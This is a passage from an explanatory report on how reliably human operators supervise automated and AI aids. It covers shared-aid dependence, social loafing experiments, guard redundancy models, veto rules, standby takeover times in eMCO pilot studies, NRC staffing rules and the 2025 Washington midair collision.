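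The handbook is even stricter about walk-around inspections, in which staff tour the plant looking for equipment in the wrong state. It gives a recognition rate of about 95% for one inspector with a checklist and 99% for two who share it, one reading and one looking. Swain and Guttmann attribute the gain entirely to better use of the checklist, which they think only about half of inspectors use properly. Without a checklist, they treat two inspectors as equal to one. All of these figures are expert estimates.

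The handbook is far older than AI advice, but an AI aid that both operators consult creates dependence in the same way as a shared sensor. Suppose that an AI monitor flags 95% of faults. When it flags one, each operator misses it 2% of the time, and when it stays silent, each misses it 60% of the time. Each operator then misses 4.9% of all faults:

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049

If the two operators' misses were independent, both would miss 0.049 × 0.049, or 0.24% of faults. But the misses cluster in the cases where the AI is silent:

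0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.60² = 0.018

Both therefore miss 1.8% of faults, nearly eight times as many as if their misses were independent, even if the operators never influence each other. In the handbook's terms, a is about 0.34, between moderate and high dependence. If the second operator instead works from the raw readings and never sees the AI's output, that operator might miss 10% of faults, twice as many as the first. Both then miss 0.049 × 0.10, or 0.49%, so the pair misses far fewer faults than before even though the second operator alone misses more. The numbers are invented, and the advantage shrinks if the faults that the AI misses are also hard for a person to see.

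The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strongly a shared aid could affect a pair of operators. If two people had the same error rates as the very experienced radiologists and were otherwise independent, both would be wrong on about 3% of cases with good advice and about 30% with bad advice.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared pairs with individuals monitoring events with an automated aid. They counted errors of omission (failing to respond because the automation gave no warning) and errors of commission (following its wrong instructions). The pairs made as many errors as the individuals, according to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016). A 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier and colleagues found no clear advantage for crews either. The 2000 study did not record how much each person checked, so it is unclear whether the pairs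 did no better because both people shared a bias or because they put in less effort.

### Working less hard beside a partner

People often put less effort into a task when someone else shares responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. Karau and Williams, who reviewed the research in 1993, argue that people work on a shared task only as hard as they expect their own effort to matter. Loafing is worse when nobody can tell who did what, when the partner is good at the job, and when both people do the same thing. All three conditions can apply to a second operator. One diligent person can usually check an automatic system completely, so each of two operators has some reason to think their own checks are unnecessary.

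At the Technical University of Berlin, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) compared people who believed a crewmate was checking the same automation with people who believed they were working alone. Those who believed they had a crewmate checked less and were more likely to overlook the automation's failures. Neither study could establish whether a pair did better overall than one person, because people working alone already checked almost everything.

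Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied that question with 36 people, nearly all students. On a screen that imitated a chemical plant's control room, participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, drained and refilled cooling vessels by opening valves in the right order, and monitored an automatic system that reported the state of one reaction chamber after another and what it would do next. To check a report fully, a participant had to open two hidden readings. Half the participants did everything alone. The researchers told the other half that the person at the next desk, behind a partition, was checking the same automation and that only their joint result would count.

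Each person saw 144 reports in about 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 (78%), and people with a partner checked 85 (59%). Counting reports that either partner checked, the pairs reached 125 (87%), but their lead over people working alone could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

The 2016 paper concludes that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, but its figures support a weaker conclusion. If both partners had worked as hard as the lone participants and their omissions had been independent, a pair would have checked 137 reports. The real pairs achieved about half of that potential gain over working alone, which an experiment with 36 people could easily fail to confirm. The trend over time is more worrying. Most of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more often as they gained practice, while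 people with partners checked slightly less often.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured checking but not fault detection. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both, in two experiments with a similar task. People who had a partner and expected the researchers to judge only the team's result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the combined pair did no better than one person. People who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked and detected about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

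Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied sequential checks, which are closer to independent verification in a nuclear plant. Two people inspected the quality of chemical products in turn, and the second could see how well the first was doing. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

Only the newest of these studies has people check after a machine that seems to analyse things for itself. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards, which they uncovered piece by piece with a mouse. Half saw red marks that they believed a robot had already placed on the defects. The researchers had scripted the marks, which were all correct for the first three quarters of the session but missed five defects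 in the last quarter. Students with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, and students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered about the same area, took the same time and reported the same effort. The students with the robot apparently kept looking but took in less of what they saw, as some people did in Manzey's life-support experiments.

The statistical result is fragile, since it would fall just short of the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The size of the loss also depends on the comparison. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects. The robot marked 91, and its partners found an average of 3.3 of the other five, bringing the total to about 98%, so the human check was still worth having. But about 1.7 defects got past both, compared with 0.8 if the robot's partners had been as attentive as the students working alone. In *Algorithmic loafing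 and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues extend the idea to AI advice, arguing that people may follow recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them.

None of these experiments tested two licensed operators supervising an AI. Their participants were mostly students who worked for 90 minutes or less on tasks they had just learned. In the 2016 experiment, the partners could not see each other's screens and were told not to talk, whereas real crews call out readings and ask each other questions. Trained operators who answer personally for the plant may loaf less. But people in a laboratory know that someone is studying them, which tends to hide loafing. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch says the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring and feedback,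 and Cymek says researchers need to test this on skilled workers in real workplaces.

### When two are worse than one

The Berlin figures make it possible to calculate when loafing would wipe out the benefit of a second person. Let d be the probability that one operator working alone detects a fault. If sharing the job cuts each person's detection rate by a quarter, as in the 2018 experiments, each detects with probability 0.75d. If their misses are otherwise independent, the pair detects with probability

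1 − (1 − 0.75d)² = 1.5d − 0.5625d²

This is greater than d only if 0.5d is greater than 0.5625d², so d must be below 0.5 ÷ 0.5625 = 8/9, or about 89%.

| One operator alone detects | Each of two detects | The pair detects |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 89.4% |
| 99% | 74% | 93% |

An operator who misses one fault in ten is just above the threshold. With this much loafing, adding a second operator raises the misses slightly, from 10% to 10.6%, instead of cutting them tenfold. The threshold falls quickly as loafing increases. If sharing the task lowers each person's detection rate by a tenth, the pair misses fewer faults than one operator alone when d is below about 99%. If it lowers the rate by a third, the limit is 75%, and if it lowers the rate by half, the pair never does better.

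Dependence between the operators lowers the limit further, because it makes the extra misses caused by loafing more likely to coincide. If loafing again cuts each operator's detection rate by a quarter, the limit is about 87% at low dependence, 81% at moderate dependence and 44% at high dependence.

A second watcher is therefore most valuable for faults that one person often misses, such as a slow drift late in a shift. A second person adds little, and could do some harm, when the signal is a flashing alarm tile that a lone operator almost always answers. The calculation assumes that the loss stays at a quarter whatever the value of d, which nobody has shown. Operators might not slacken at all on an alarm that is hard to ignore.

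### Sagan's warning about adding people

Scott Sagan of Stanford University made a broader case against adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could backfire.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. An extra person can make the whole system fail, for example if a new guard is working for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the job. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. In a control room, a supervisor might allow more tests at once, or run closer to a limit, because two people are watching the panels. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design writer Don Norman, endorses the argument and adds that many attempts to improve security weaken it.

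In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends heavily on that assumption. If each extra guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, the chance that at least one guard succeeds follows a very different curve as guards are added. The table gives that chance under each assumption.

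| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thinks multiplication is more plausible, since facilities around the world use large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that each guard becomes useless once there are six. But he stresses that no public data show the true curve. He also suggests reasons why extra people might make each person more effective. For instance, guards who expect attackers to overwhelm them may run away, but might stay if there were enough of them to win.

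The disagreement matters less for the choice between one operator and two, because the second person helps under all three assumptions, including Sagan's, and the curves diverge mainly from the third person onwards. Shirking alone is therefore a poor argument against a second operator unless the first is already very good. Shared failures are a stronger argument. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a simulation of a generic security system that supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures made the system backfire as it gained guards, and shirking wasted effort and made the shared failures worse. Bolder operation did not make the system backfire. However, a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, and these were Sagan's own hypotheses about guards.

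Bunn suggests getting real evidence from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage to test their guards. The results could show how performance changes with the number of guards, though he warns that people try harder when they know they are being tested. Control room simulators could test operators in a similar way, with faults inserted into long, dull sessions watched by one or two people.

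### Who may stop the process

The benefit of a second operator also depends on what happens when the two disagree. A plant can let either operator stop the process alone or require both to agree. Suppose each operator misses 10% of real faults and wants to stop for 1% of harmless disturbances. The table compares the two rules over 100 real faults and 1,000 harmless disturbances, first assuming independent judgements and then assuming the handbook's high dependence for both kinds of error.

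| Rule | Faults missed, independent | False stops, independent | Faults missed, high dependence | False stops, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Either may stop | 1 | 20 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Both must agree | 19 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 5 |

If either operator can stop the process, it continues through a real fault only when both miss it, but a mistake by either causes a false stop. If both must agree to stop, false stops almost disappear, but a fault gets through when either operator misses it, so two people miss nearly twice as many faults as one. The more the operators tend to make the same errors, the closer the results under both rules are to those of a single operator.

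Letting either operator stop the process is the better rule where a missed fault can kill people and a false stop costs only money. The rule is less attractive where stopping is itself dangerous, or where false stops are so frequent that managers discourage them. Reaching agreement also takes time. The operator who waits for the tank's alarm finishes with one minute left, so a two-minute discussion would make the tank overflow.

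Requiring agreement makes sense when the action itself is dangerous. Bunn describes the two-man rule for handling nuclear weapons, which ensures that no insider can act alone, and Russia's weapons guards work in threes. Most US nuclear utilities similarly want a colleague to agree before an operator moves a control. In these cases, any one person can prevent the dangerous step by refusing to agree.

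If an AI acts unless someone vetoes it, either operator should be able to veto. If it needs approval, asking both operators to approve gives two chances to catch a wrong recommendation, but also two chances to delay a correct one, which could be serious in an emergency.

### Getting the benefit back

The most direct remedy, based on the 2018 experiments, is to let each operator know that someone will look at their individual performance. A control room could record which readings each person opens, insert simulated faults during quiet periods and discuss the results with each operator separately. Asking people how hard they tried would not work, because in the 2016 experiment people with partners reported the same motivation as people without, although they checked a quarter less. The students with the robot also thought they had worked hard and done well.

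Asking inspectors for their results is a better safeguard than requiring their signatures. Swain and Guttmann give no extra credit when inspectors must initial each line of a checklist instead of ticking it, because "a mark is a mark" and initialling soon becomes routine. They estimate that an inspector forgets a single special instruction about once in 1,000 times. If the person who gave the instruction asks for the result, Swain and Guttmann put the chance at zero, because the question will remind an inspector who forgot.

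In a blind check, the second operator reads the instruments and reaches a diagnosis before hearing the first operator's answer or the AI's. This addresses the problem that Cymek and Manzey found, where a good first inspector makes the second complacent. It also removes some of the dependence that comes from knowing what to expect. A blind check does not help if both people read the same faulty gauge, so the second operator should use a different instrument if there is one. Blind checking also takes time, so it is easier to fit into a routine check than into the last minutes before a tank overflows.

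Giving the operators separate duties makes each person's contribution visible and hard to replace, and people loaf less under both conditions. But if a supervisor divides the panels so that only one person watches the tank, nobody else can catch what that person misses. A better division is by source of evidence, with one operator following the AI's alerts and the other following trends in the raw readings from the same equipment. The two still have to talk, which takes some of their attention away from the displays. If a supervisor gives the second operator another job, only one person is left watching, as in the case of the assistant controller diverted in the Washington tower in 2025.

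## How quickly a standby operator can take over

An operator who has left the panels for another job but can be called back is on standby, as is an engineer in an office down the corridor or a supervisor asleep at home. Somebody on watch, or a machine, has to notice the fault and call the standby operator, who then has to arrive, catch up and act in time.

### Three grades of standby

A standby operator can take over fastest when working on something else at the next console, as the balance-of-plant operator in a reactor control room often is. This operator hears the alarms and the crew's conversation, and so has a rough idea of what the plant is doing. An operator who is resting on site or out on a round has to return to the control room, and may have to wake up first. An operator on call elsewhere has to answer the phone, then travel to the plant or connect to its data, and starts without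 knowing what has happened during the shift.

Distance also makes a standby operator's judgment less dependent on the crew's, because an operator who has not been watching the same faulty gauge all night is less likely to share the crew's misunderstanding. The operator best able to correct a shared mistake is therefore often the one who takes longest to arrive.

### Adding up the takeover

A standby operator can correct the fault only if

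time until the call + time to arrive + time to wake fully + time for the briefing + time to choose and act + time for the action to take effect < time available

Some steps of a takeover can overlap. An operator who drives in from home wakes up on the way, and one who is still groggy can read the displays before the briefing starts.

The tank from the earlier example overflows 20 minutes after its valve sticks open, and its alarm sounds at minute ten. Suppose the operator on watch calls for help as soon as the alarm sounds. The times after the alarm are invented, except for the 15 minutes for waking, which is the recovery time researchers set in one of the flight simulator experiments described below.

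| Minutes spent | Colleague at the next console | Colleague asleep on site | Colleague on call at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the alarm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Calling | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Arriving | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Waking fully | 0 | 15 | 0 (on the way) |
| Briefing | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Choosing and acting | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Taking effect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 39 | 53 |
| Left over from 20 | 2 | 19 too late | 33 too late |

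Only the colleague at the next console finishes in time, with little to spare. If the tank filled at a quarter of the speed, the alarm would sound at minute 40 and the tank would overflow at minute 80. The colleague asleep on site would then finish at minute 69, with 11 minutes left, and the colleague at home would finish at minute 83, three minutes too late. If the operator on watch called at minute 12, on seeing the level start to rise, the colleague at home would finish with 25 minutes left.

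Calling the standby operator early saves more time than anything the standby operator can do. But early calls also bring people in for false alarms, which makes operators reluctant to call.

### One pilot flying while the other rests

The best measurements of a takeover come from aviation. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights need fewer pilots. They call this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether it could be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

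Taking over is easier in a cockpit than in many plants because the resting pilot is only metres away and has the same training as the pilot at the controls. But a crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to gain time to think, whereas a protection system can shut down a reactor. The findings on waking up and catching up on the situation probably apply to control rooms better than the findings on how much time a crew has. These studies used conventional autopilots, and none tested AI.

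European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes. The pilot should not have control of the aircraft during the 20-minute recovery period that follows, and then receives a briefing. In the manufacturers' concept, the rest lasts 120 to 150 minutes. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect the briefing after this longer rest to be more extensive than the one after a nap.

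In a planned takeover, the resting pilot wakes and, while the grogginess passes, reads the aircraft's status pages and the latest weather without disturbing the other pilot. The flying pilot then reports what happened during the rest, and the two agree who will do what. In an emergency, the pilots don't follow this sequence. Zon and Roelen assume that if there is a fire on board, the flying pilot will call the resting pilot at once and may send them to fight it while they are still half asleep.

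After a sudden loss of cabin pressure, a resting pilot may not have time to take over. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the pilot has to wake, understand what is wrong and put on an oxygen mask, and Zon and Roelen could not tell whether 15 seconds would be enough. They assume that an aircraft approved for flights with a resting pilot would start the emergency descent by itself. In a plant, too, if an emergency leaves less time than a takeover needs, only equipment or someone already at the controls can act in time, and the standby operator can help only afterwards.

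### When nobody is left to call

Sometimes the person on watch collapses or falls asleep, and nobody can call the standby operator to take over. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that medical problems incapacitate a pilot in flight up to 0.45 times per million flight hours. Fatigue is much more common. It was the kind of incapacitation or impairment that pilots mentioned most often in the report's survey of European pilots, which had 6,300 usable responses.

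In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that something was wrong, and 90 seconds on average. For a pilot alone in the cockpit, Zon and Roelen consider having a member of the cabin crew look in every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the crew member would find out after seven and a half minutes on average and 15 at most. The crew member might not notice a pilot who was confused but upright, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

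Cameras that track the eyelids can detect drowsiness, but the researchers doubted that they work reliably in all light and with sunglasses, and found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. A device that requires the pilot to respond at intervals, like the one train drivers have, would have to avoid false alarms and distraction. The same problem arises when an operator is alone in a control room at night, and the takeover time should be counted from the moment the operator is incapacitated, not from when someone notices.

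### How long the grogginess lasts

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor performance that follow waking. For the same European project, Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023), in *Duration of sleep inertia*, reviewed 70 studies, 45 of which measured how long it lasts. In 36 of those 45, the impairment was gone within 35 minutes. Most of the studies defined its end as the point when performance no longer differed significantly from a baseline. A small study can miss a remaining difference, so some of these durations are probably too short.

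A few researchers instead fitted a curve in which the impairment shrinks by a constant proportion each minute. After a full night's sleep, their time constants for measured performance were 18 minutes on a memory task and 70 minutes on mental arithmetic. The share of the initial impairment that remains after t minutes is

e^(−t ÷ time constant)

With the shorter time constant, 43% of the impairment remains after 15 minutes and 14% after 35 minutes, while with the longer one, 81% remains after 15 minutes and 61% after 35. A fixed recovery period of 15 or 20 minutes is therefore a convention, and some impairment may outlast it.

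Of the people studied in the review, process operators from an oil refinery were the most similar to control room staff. Sallinen and colleagues tested them in a laboratory in 1998. The operators napped for 30 or 50 minutes and woke at about 2 a.m. or shortly before 5. Their reactions to a visual signal returned to normal within 10 to 15 minutes of waking, whatever the length or time of the nap. But diagnosing a fault is harder than reacting to a signal, and the ability to do it may take longer to recover.

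Only two studies in the review dealt with decisions. In one, researchers woke people at night and had them direct crews against a simulated wildfire. The participants performed at about half their best for the first three minutes and had recovered most of the loss after 20 minutes. In the other, junior officers in the military reserve planned a response to a surprise attack. Ten of them began at about 3 a.m., six minutes after waking from three hours' sleep. Eight of these failed, and four could not cope when the situation changed halfway through. Of the ten who had slept through the night and been up for an hour, three failed. The woken officers were short of sleep, newly awake and working at the worst hour of the night, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these conditions. A standby operator called at 3 a.m. may well face all three.

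Sleep debt slows recovery. In one experiment, people who had slept eight hours a day recovered in 10 to 20 minutes, while people who had slept 5.6 hours a day for weeks were still impaired after 70 minutes.

An operator who takes control quickly may also control poorly at first. In three driving simulator studies, researchers woke people who had fallen asleep in a highly automated car and asked them to take the wheel. Every driver did so in the time allowed, even when it was only 15 seconds, but for the next three to five minutes they strayed up to 0.25 metres in their lane. A blood alcohol level of 0.08% had caused a deviation of 0.05 metres in the same simulator. A plant that counts the takeover as complete when the standby operator touches the controls would overlook this period of poorer control.

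The most promising remedies in the review were short naps of 20 minutes or less, caffeine and light. In one simulated night shift, taking 200 milligrams of caffeine just before a half-hour nap removed the impairment on waking at 4 a.m., but it also shortened the sleep by about ten minutes. Long naps give more lasting benefit than short ones, so an operator resting for the second half of a night shift may want a long nap, even though it makes a sudden call more dangerous.

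Asking the standby operator whether they feel ready is a poor test of readiness. In 23 of the 30 studies that compared how sleepy people felt with how well they performed, the two did not match.

### Two experiments in flight simulators

The European researchers tried to measure the whole takeover with working pilots. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which five crews flew a simulated Airbus A320. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6.30 a.m. the first officer settled down in the cockpit seat with a blanket, and the captain flew alone.

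Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. In the two crews with usable sleep recordings, the first officer had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for about four minutes.

Crews whose first officer had just been woken were about as fast at the urgent steps as crews whose first officer had been awake for an hour. On average, they pushed the fire button after 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. They took longer to clear the fire warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, mainly because one crew needed 11, but the researchers did not consider that step urgent. One of the three woken first officers judged himself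 unfit to act, and his captain did both jobs, successfully but with more effort.

Fischer and colleagues concluded that sleep inertia had not slowed the crews in this scenario. But they compared only three crews with two, too few for a statistical test, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. They had planned for ten crews, but after ten months of recruiting unpaid volunteers they had only five. The first officers also woke from light sleep in the morning, which is easier than waking from deep sleep at 4 a.m.

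The crews' accounts afterwards may matter more for control rooms. They found it hard to work as a crew again, partly because one pilot had just woken and partly because he had not been following the flight for so long. One captain slowed his own work to give the first officer time to wake. Letting one person rest can also tire the person who has to call them back. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly dozed off.

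Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report the second experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. This time the captain rested and the first officer usually flew. The captains waited, awake, in a briefing room or at a coffee bar, and the researchers brought them back after a set interval of two or three minutes. The experiment therefore cannot show how quickly a captain wakes or walks back, but it is informative about the call, the briefing and the decisions.

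In one scenario, the first hydraulic failure was on a written list of reasons to call the resting pilot, and all nine flying pilots called within about three minutes. In the other, a passenger fell ill, improved and then got worse, and the pilots had to judge for themselves when to call. Four called after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing, about 25 minutes after the first message. Several pilots said they would hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason, and those who called early tended to have less to do. A plant could remove much of this hesitation by listing when the operator must call.

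The procedure required the captain to sit and watch for 15 minutes after the call, as if recovering from sleep. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke this rule by making calculations, entering data or joining in decisions. Pilots called the wait artificial, and some thought people should judge their own readiness. Research on sleep inertia gives good reason to doubt this, but none of these captains had slept, so they may have been right about themselves. Still, a rule that experienced captains break when wide awake will be hard to enforce in a real emergency.

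In eight runs, by contrast, the flying pilot decided on a diversion without waiting for the captain to return and recover. The crew later corrected four of those decisions. One pilot set course for Lisbon, having overlooked that the airport had closed. Another pilot waited so that the captain could take part in the decision, but this meant flying on towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, with both hydraulic systems failing.

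The pilot heading for Lisbon found his mistake while explaining the situation to the captain, so a briefing can help the person who gives it. It can also pass on an error, because the newcomer first hears a diagnosis that may be wrong. Some captains instead worked through the aircraft's own list of failures before talking. This takes a little longer but keeps the second judgement more independent, like the blind checks described earlier.

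In both scenarios, returning captains rated their understanding of the situation higher than the flying pilots rated theirs. Most of the captains credited the A350's clear status pages. Several thought a fault that the aircraft could not identify would have been harder. The same would be true in a plant whose alarms do not show what started the trouble. Cho and Lee's AI display for reactor crews might help a returning operator understand the situation faster, but it has not yet been tested with operators.

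### The verdict on reduced crews

Zon and Roelen concluded in 2025 that safety equal to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main reasons were that equipment detects an incapacitated pilot less well than a colleague does, that nothing yet replaces the check one pilot makes on the other, and that it is unclear what a newly woken pilot can safely do. They also noted that healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits to the toilet, and a pilot flying alone cannot leave the seat.

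Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise, and that better systems, procedures and training can make up for the missing second pilot. They told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot, but did not describe the equipment or say how well it detects a problem. Pilot unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States, want at least two pilots on the flight deck throughout the flight.

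The European conclusion supports the unions on the burden of proof, but it does not show that the concept is dangerous. The researchers could not assess systems whose details they never saw. In the researchers' own experiments, crews coped, though the numbers were small and the conditions fairly mild. Zon and Roelen also expected no real savings unless regulators let pilots work longer duty periods, which pilots in the second experiment feared. If a flight can legally reach its destination only when both pilots get their planned rest, waking a colleague means diverting, which gives the pilot on watch another reason not to call.

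### Engineering help for a reactor crew

Nuclear plants have used a standby expert for more than four decades. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the crew did not realise for over two hours that a relief valve had stuck open and was draining the reactor's coolant. A supervisor who had come in for the next shift knew less than the crew about what had happened in that time, but he had not settled on their wrong explanation. He suspected the valve and had a backup valve closed.

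The NRC introduced the shift technical advisor in response to that accident to provide this kind of fresh judgement, but an advisor ten minutes away is much more useful in a long, confusing accident than in a fast one. If the tank's operator called when the alarm sounded, the advisor could arrive just as the tank overflowed. Since 1985 the NRC has also let plants give the role to a senior operator already on the crew. This removes the walk and most of the briefing, but the advisor may then have shared the crew's misunderstanding from the start.

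The NRC later approved a control room plan without an advisor for small modular reactors designed by the American company NuScale. The crew has much less to do in an emergency because, in the accidents that the designers had to plan for, the reactor shuts down and cools itself without operators, outside power or added water. A misdiagnosis therefore does less harm, and there is more time to correct it. NuScale also ran simulator trials with crews that had no advisor.

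A rule the NRC adopted in 2026 requires engineering help to be available to the crew. Help can come from an engineer on site or elsewhere, and the steps in taking over differ. An engineer on site has to reach the control room and then learn what has happened. An engineer elsewhere doesn't have to travel, but has to answer the call, connect and see the same readings as the crew, and can do none of this if the fault has also cut the link. In both cases, a response time that ends when the engineer arrives or answers the call leaves out the briefing, which takes five minutes of the 20-minute fault in the table above.

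## The 2025 Washington midair collision and the decision to combine two tower positions

A standby operator can help only if someone decides to call them in. On the night of 29 January 2025, the control tower at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport had other qualified staff available, but one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River. The collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft.

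The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, finished its report in January 2026. The tower's warning software was conventional, but a control room that uses AI faces the same staffing question of who notices that one person is no longer enough, and how soon.

### The last two minutes

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy describes the board's reconstruction of the accident. American Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita was heading for runway 1. The local controller needed larger gaps between arrivals so that waiting airplanes could take off, and asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead. They agreed, which put them on a path close to a published helicopter route along the river. An Army Black Hawk was flying south on that route.

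About two minutes before the collision, with the aircraft 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot reported it in sight and requested visual separation, which meant the crew would keep clear of the jet by eye. The controller approved the request and turned to other traffic. Visual separation has no minimum distance. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft a mile and a half apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

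Twenty seconds before impact, the controller asked whether the helicopter still had the jet in sight, and then told it to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, and the crew did not hear the words "pass behind that". The instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight. The helicopter and the jet collided about 278 feet above the water.

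### Nine people on duty

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists nine people on shift. Five were in the cab, the room at the top of the tower: the local controller, an assistant local controller, a ground controller, an operations supervisor and a trainee supervisor who was handling clearances and flight data. Three more certified controllers and one in training were on break elsewhere in the facility. The tower was below its target staffing overall, but the investigators found it had enough people that night to work the airplane and helicopter positions separately.

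Controllers call two posts combined when one person works both at the same time. The tower's written procedures stated that the helicopter post "should normally be de-combined" from 10 a.m. to 9.30 p.m., but let the supervisor decide after weighing staffing, weather and traffic. The tower had combined the two posts at 3.40 p.m., more than five hours before the collision. The investigators could not find out why, because a June 2024 revision of the procedures had dropped the requirement to write down a reason. The evening supervisor had not made the decision to combine the posts. He described the arrangement as standard, although the procedures treated it as an exception at that hour.

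### When the controller needed help

The NTSB counted the aircraft on the local controller's frequencies from radar and radio recordings. Over the last 20 minutes, the total ranged from 7 to 12.

| Time before the collision | Airplanes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 1½ minutes | 7 | 5 | 12 |

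The controller told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, around the first peak. He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but then a helicopter left his airspace, the work felt manageable again, and he did not ask. He said he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived.

The second rise in traffic came mostly from airplanes, which went from four to seven while helicopters went from four to five. If the controller was counting helicopters, he could easily have missed it, although the total had passed the level that had strained him earlier. His radio transmissions rose from about 4.5 to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots made 29 transmissions, and the radio was in use for 72 of the 120 seconds.

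If the two positions had been separate, the local controller and his assistant would have had seven airplanes ninety seconds before impact, and a colleague would have had five helicopters. By then it was too late to split the positions, because someone would have had to fetch a controller from the break area, and the busiest person in the room would have had to brief the newcomer. The time to do it was about ten minutes earlier, when the local controller first felt the strain and still had time to explain the traffic to somebody. The investigators found nothing in the tower's procedures or training documents about how or when a controller should ask for relief. A person whose workload is rising is also a poor judge of when it has become too much, which is one reason a tower has a supervisor.

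### Three backups that did not catch it

The assistant local controller, in effect the cab's second operator, was supposed to warn the local controller of conflicts and help him watch the airspace, the runways and the radar. Combining the posts left one fewer controller to watch traffic and added to her work by giving her two radio frequencies to monitor. She usually worked in traffic management and was working this post to keep her qualification current. In the month before the accident, she had spent 1 hour 37 minutes on it and no time on the helicopter post.

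She was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB concluded that in the last two minutes she should have been watching the sky and could have finished her notes later. The report gives two accounts of when she started writing. In its factual section, she turned to her notes after hearing the instruction to pass behind the jet, about 17 seconds before impact, but in its analysis she was already writing when the conflict alert sounded. Either way, this does not look like social loafing, because she was doing a real part of the job and the investigators thought that her workload, like the local controller's, was high.

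The supervisor was responsible for deciding when to split the posts, and he had lost track of the traffic. He remembered "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the collision, but the recordings show three to five in the last 20 minutes alone. On a five-point scale, he rated the complexity of the traffic 2, while the local controller rated it 3 or 4 and the assistant rated it 4.

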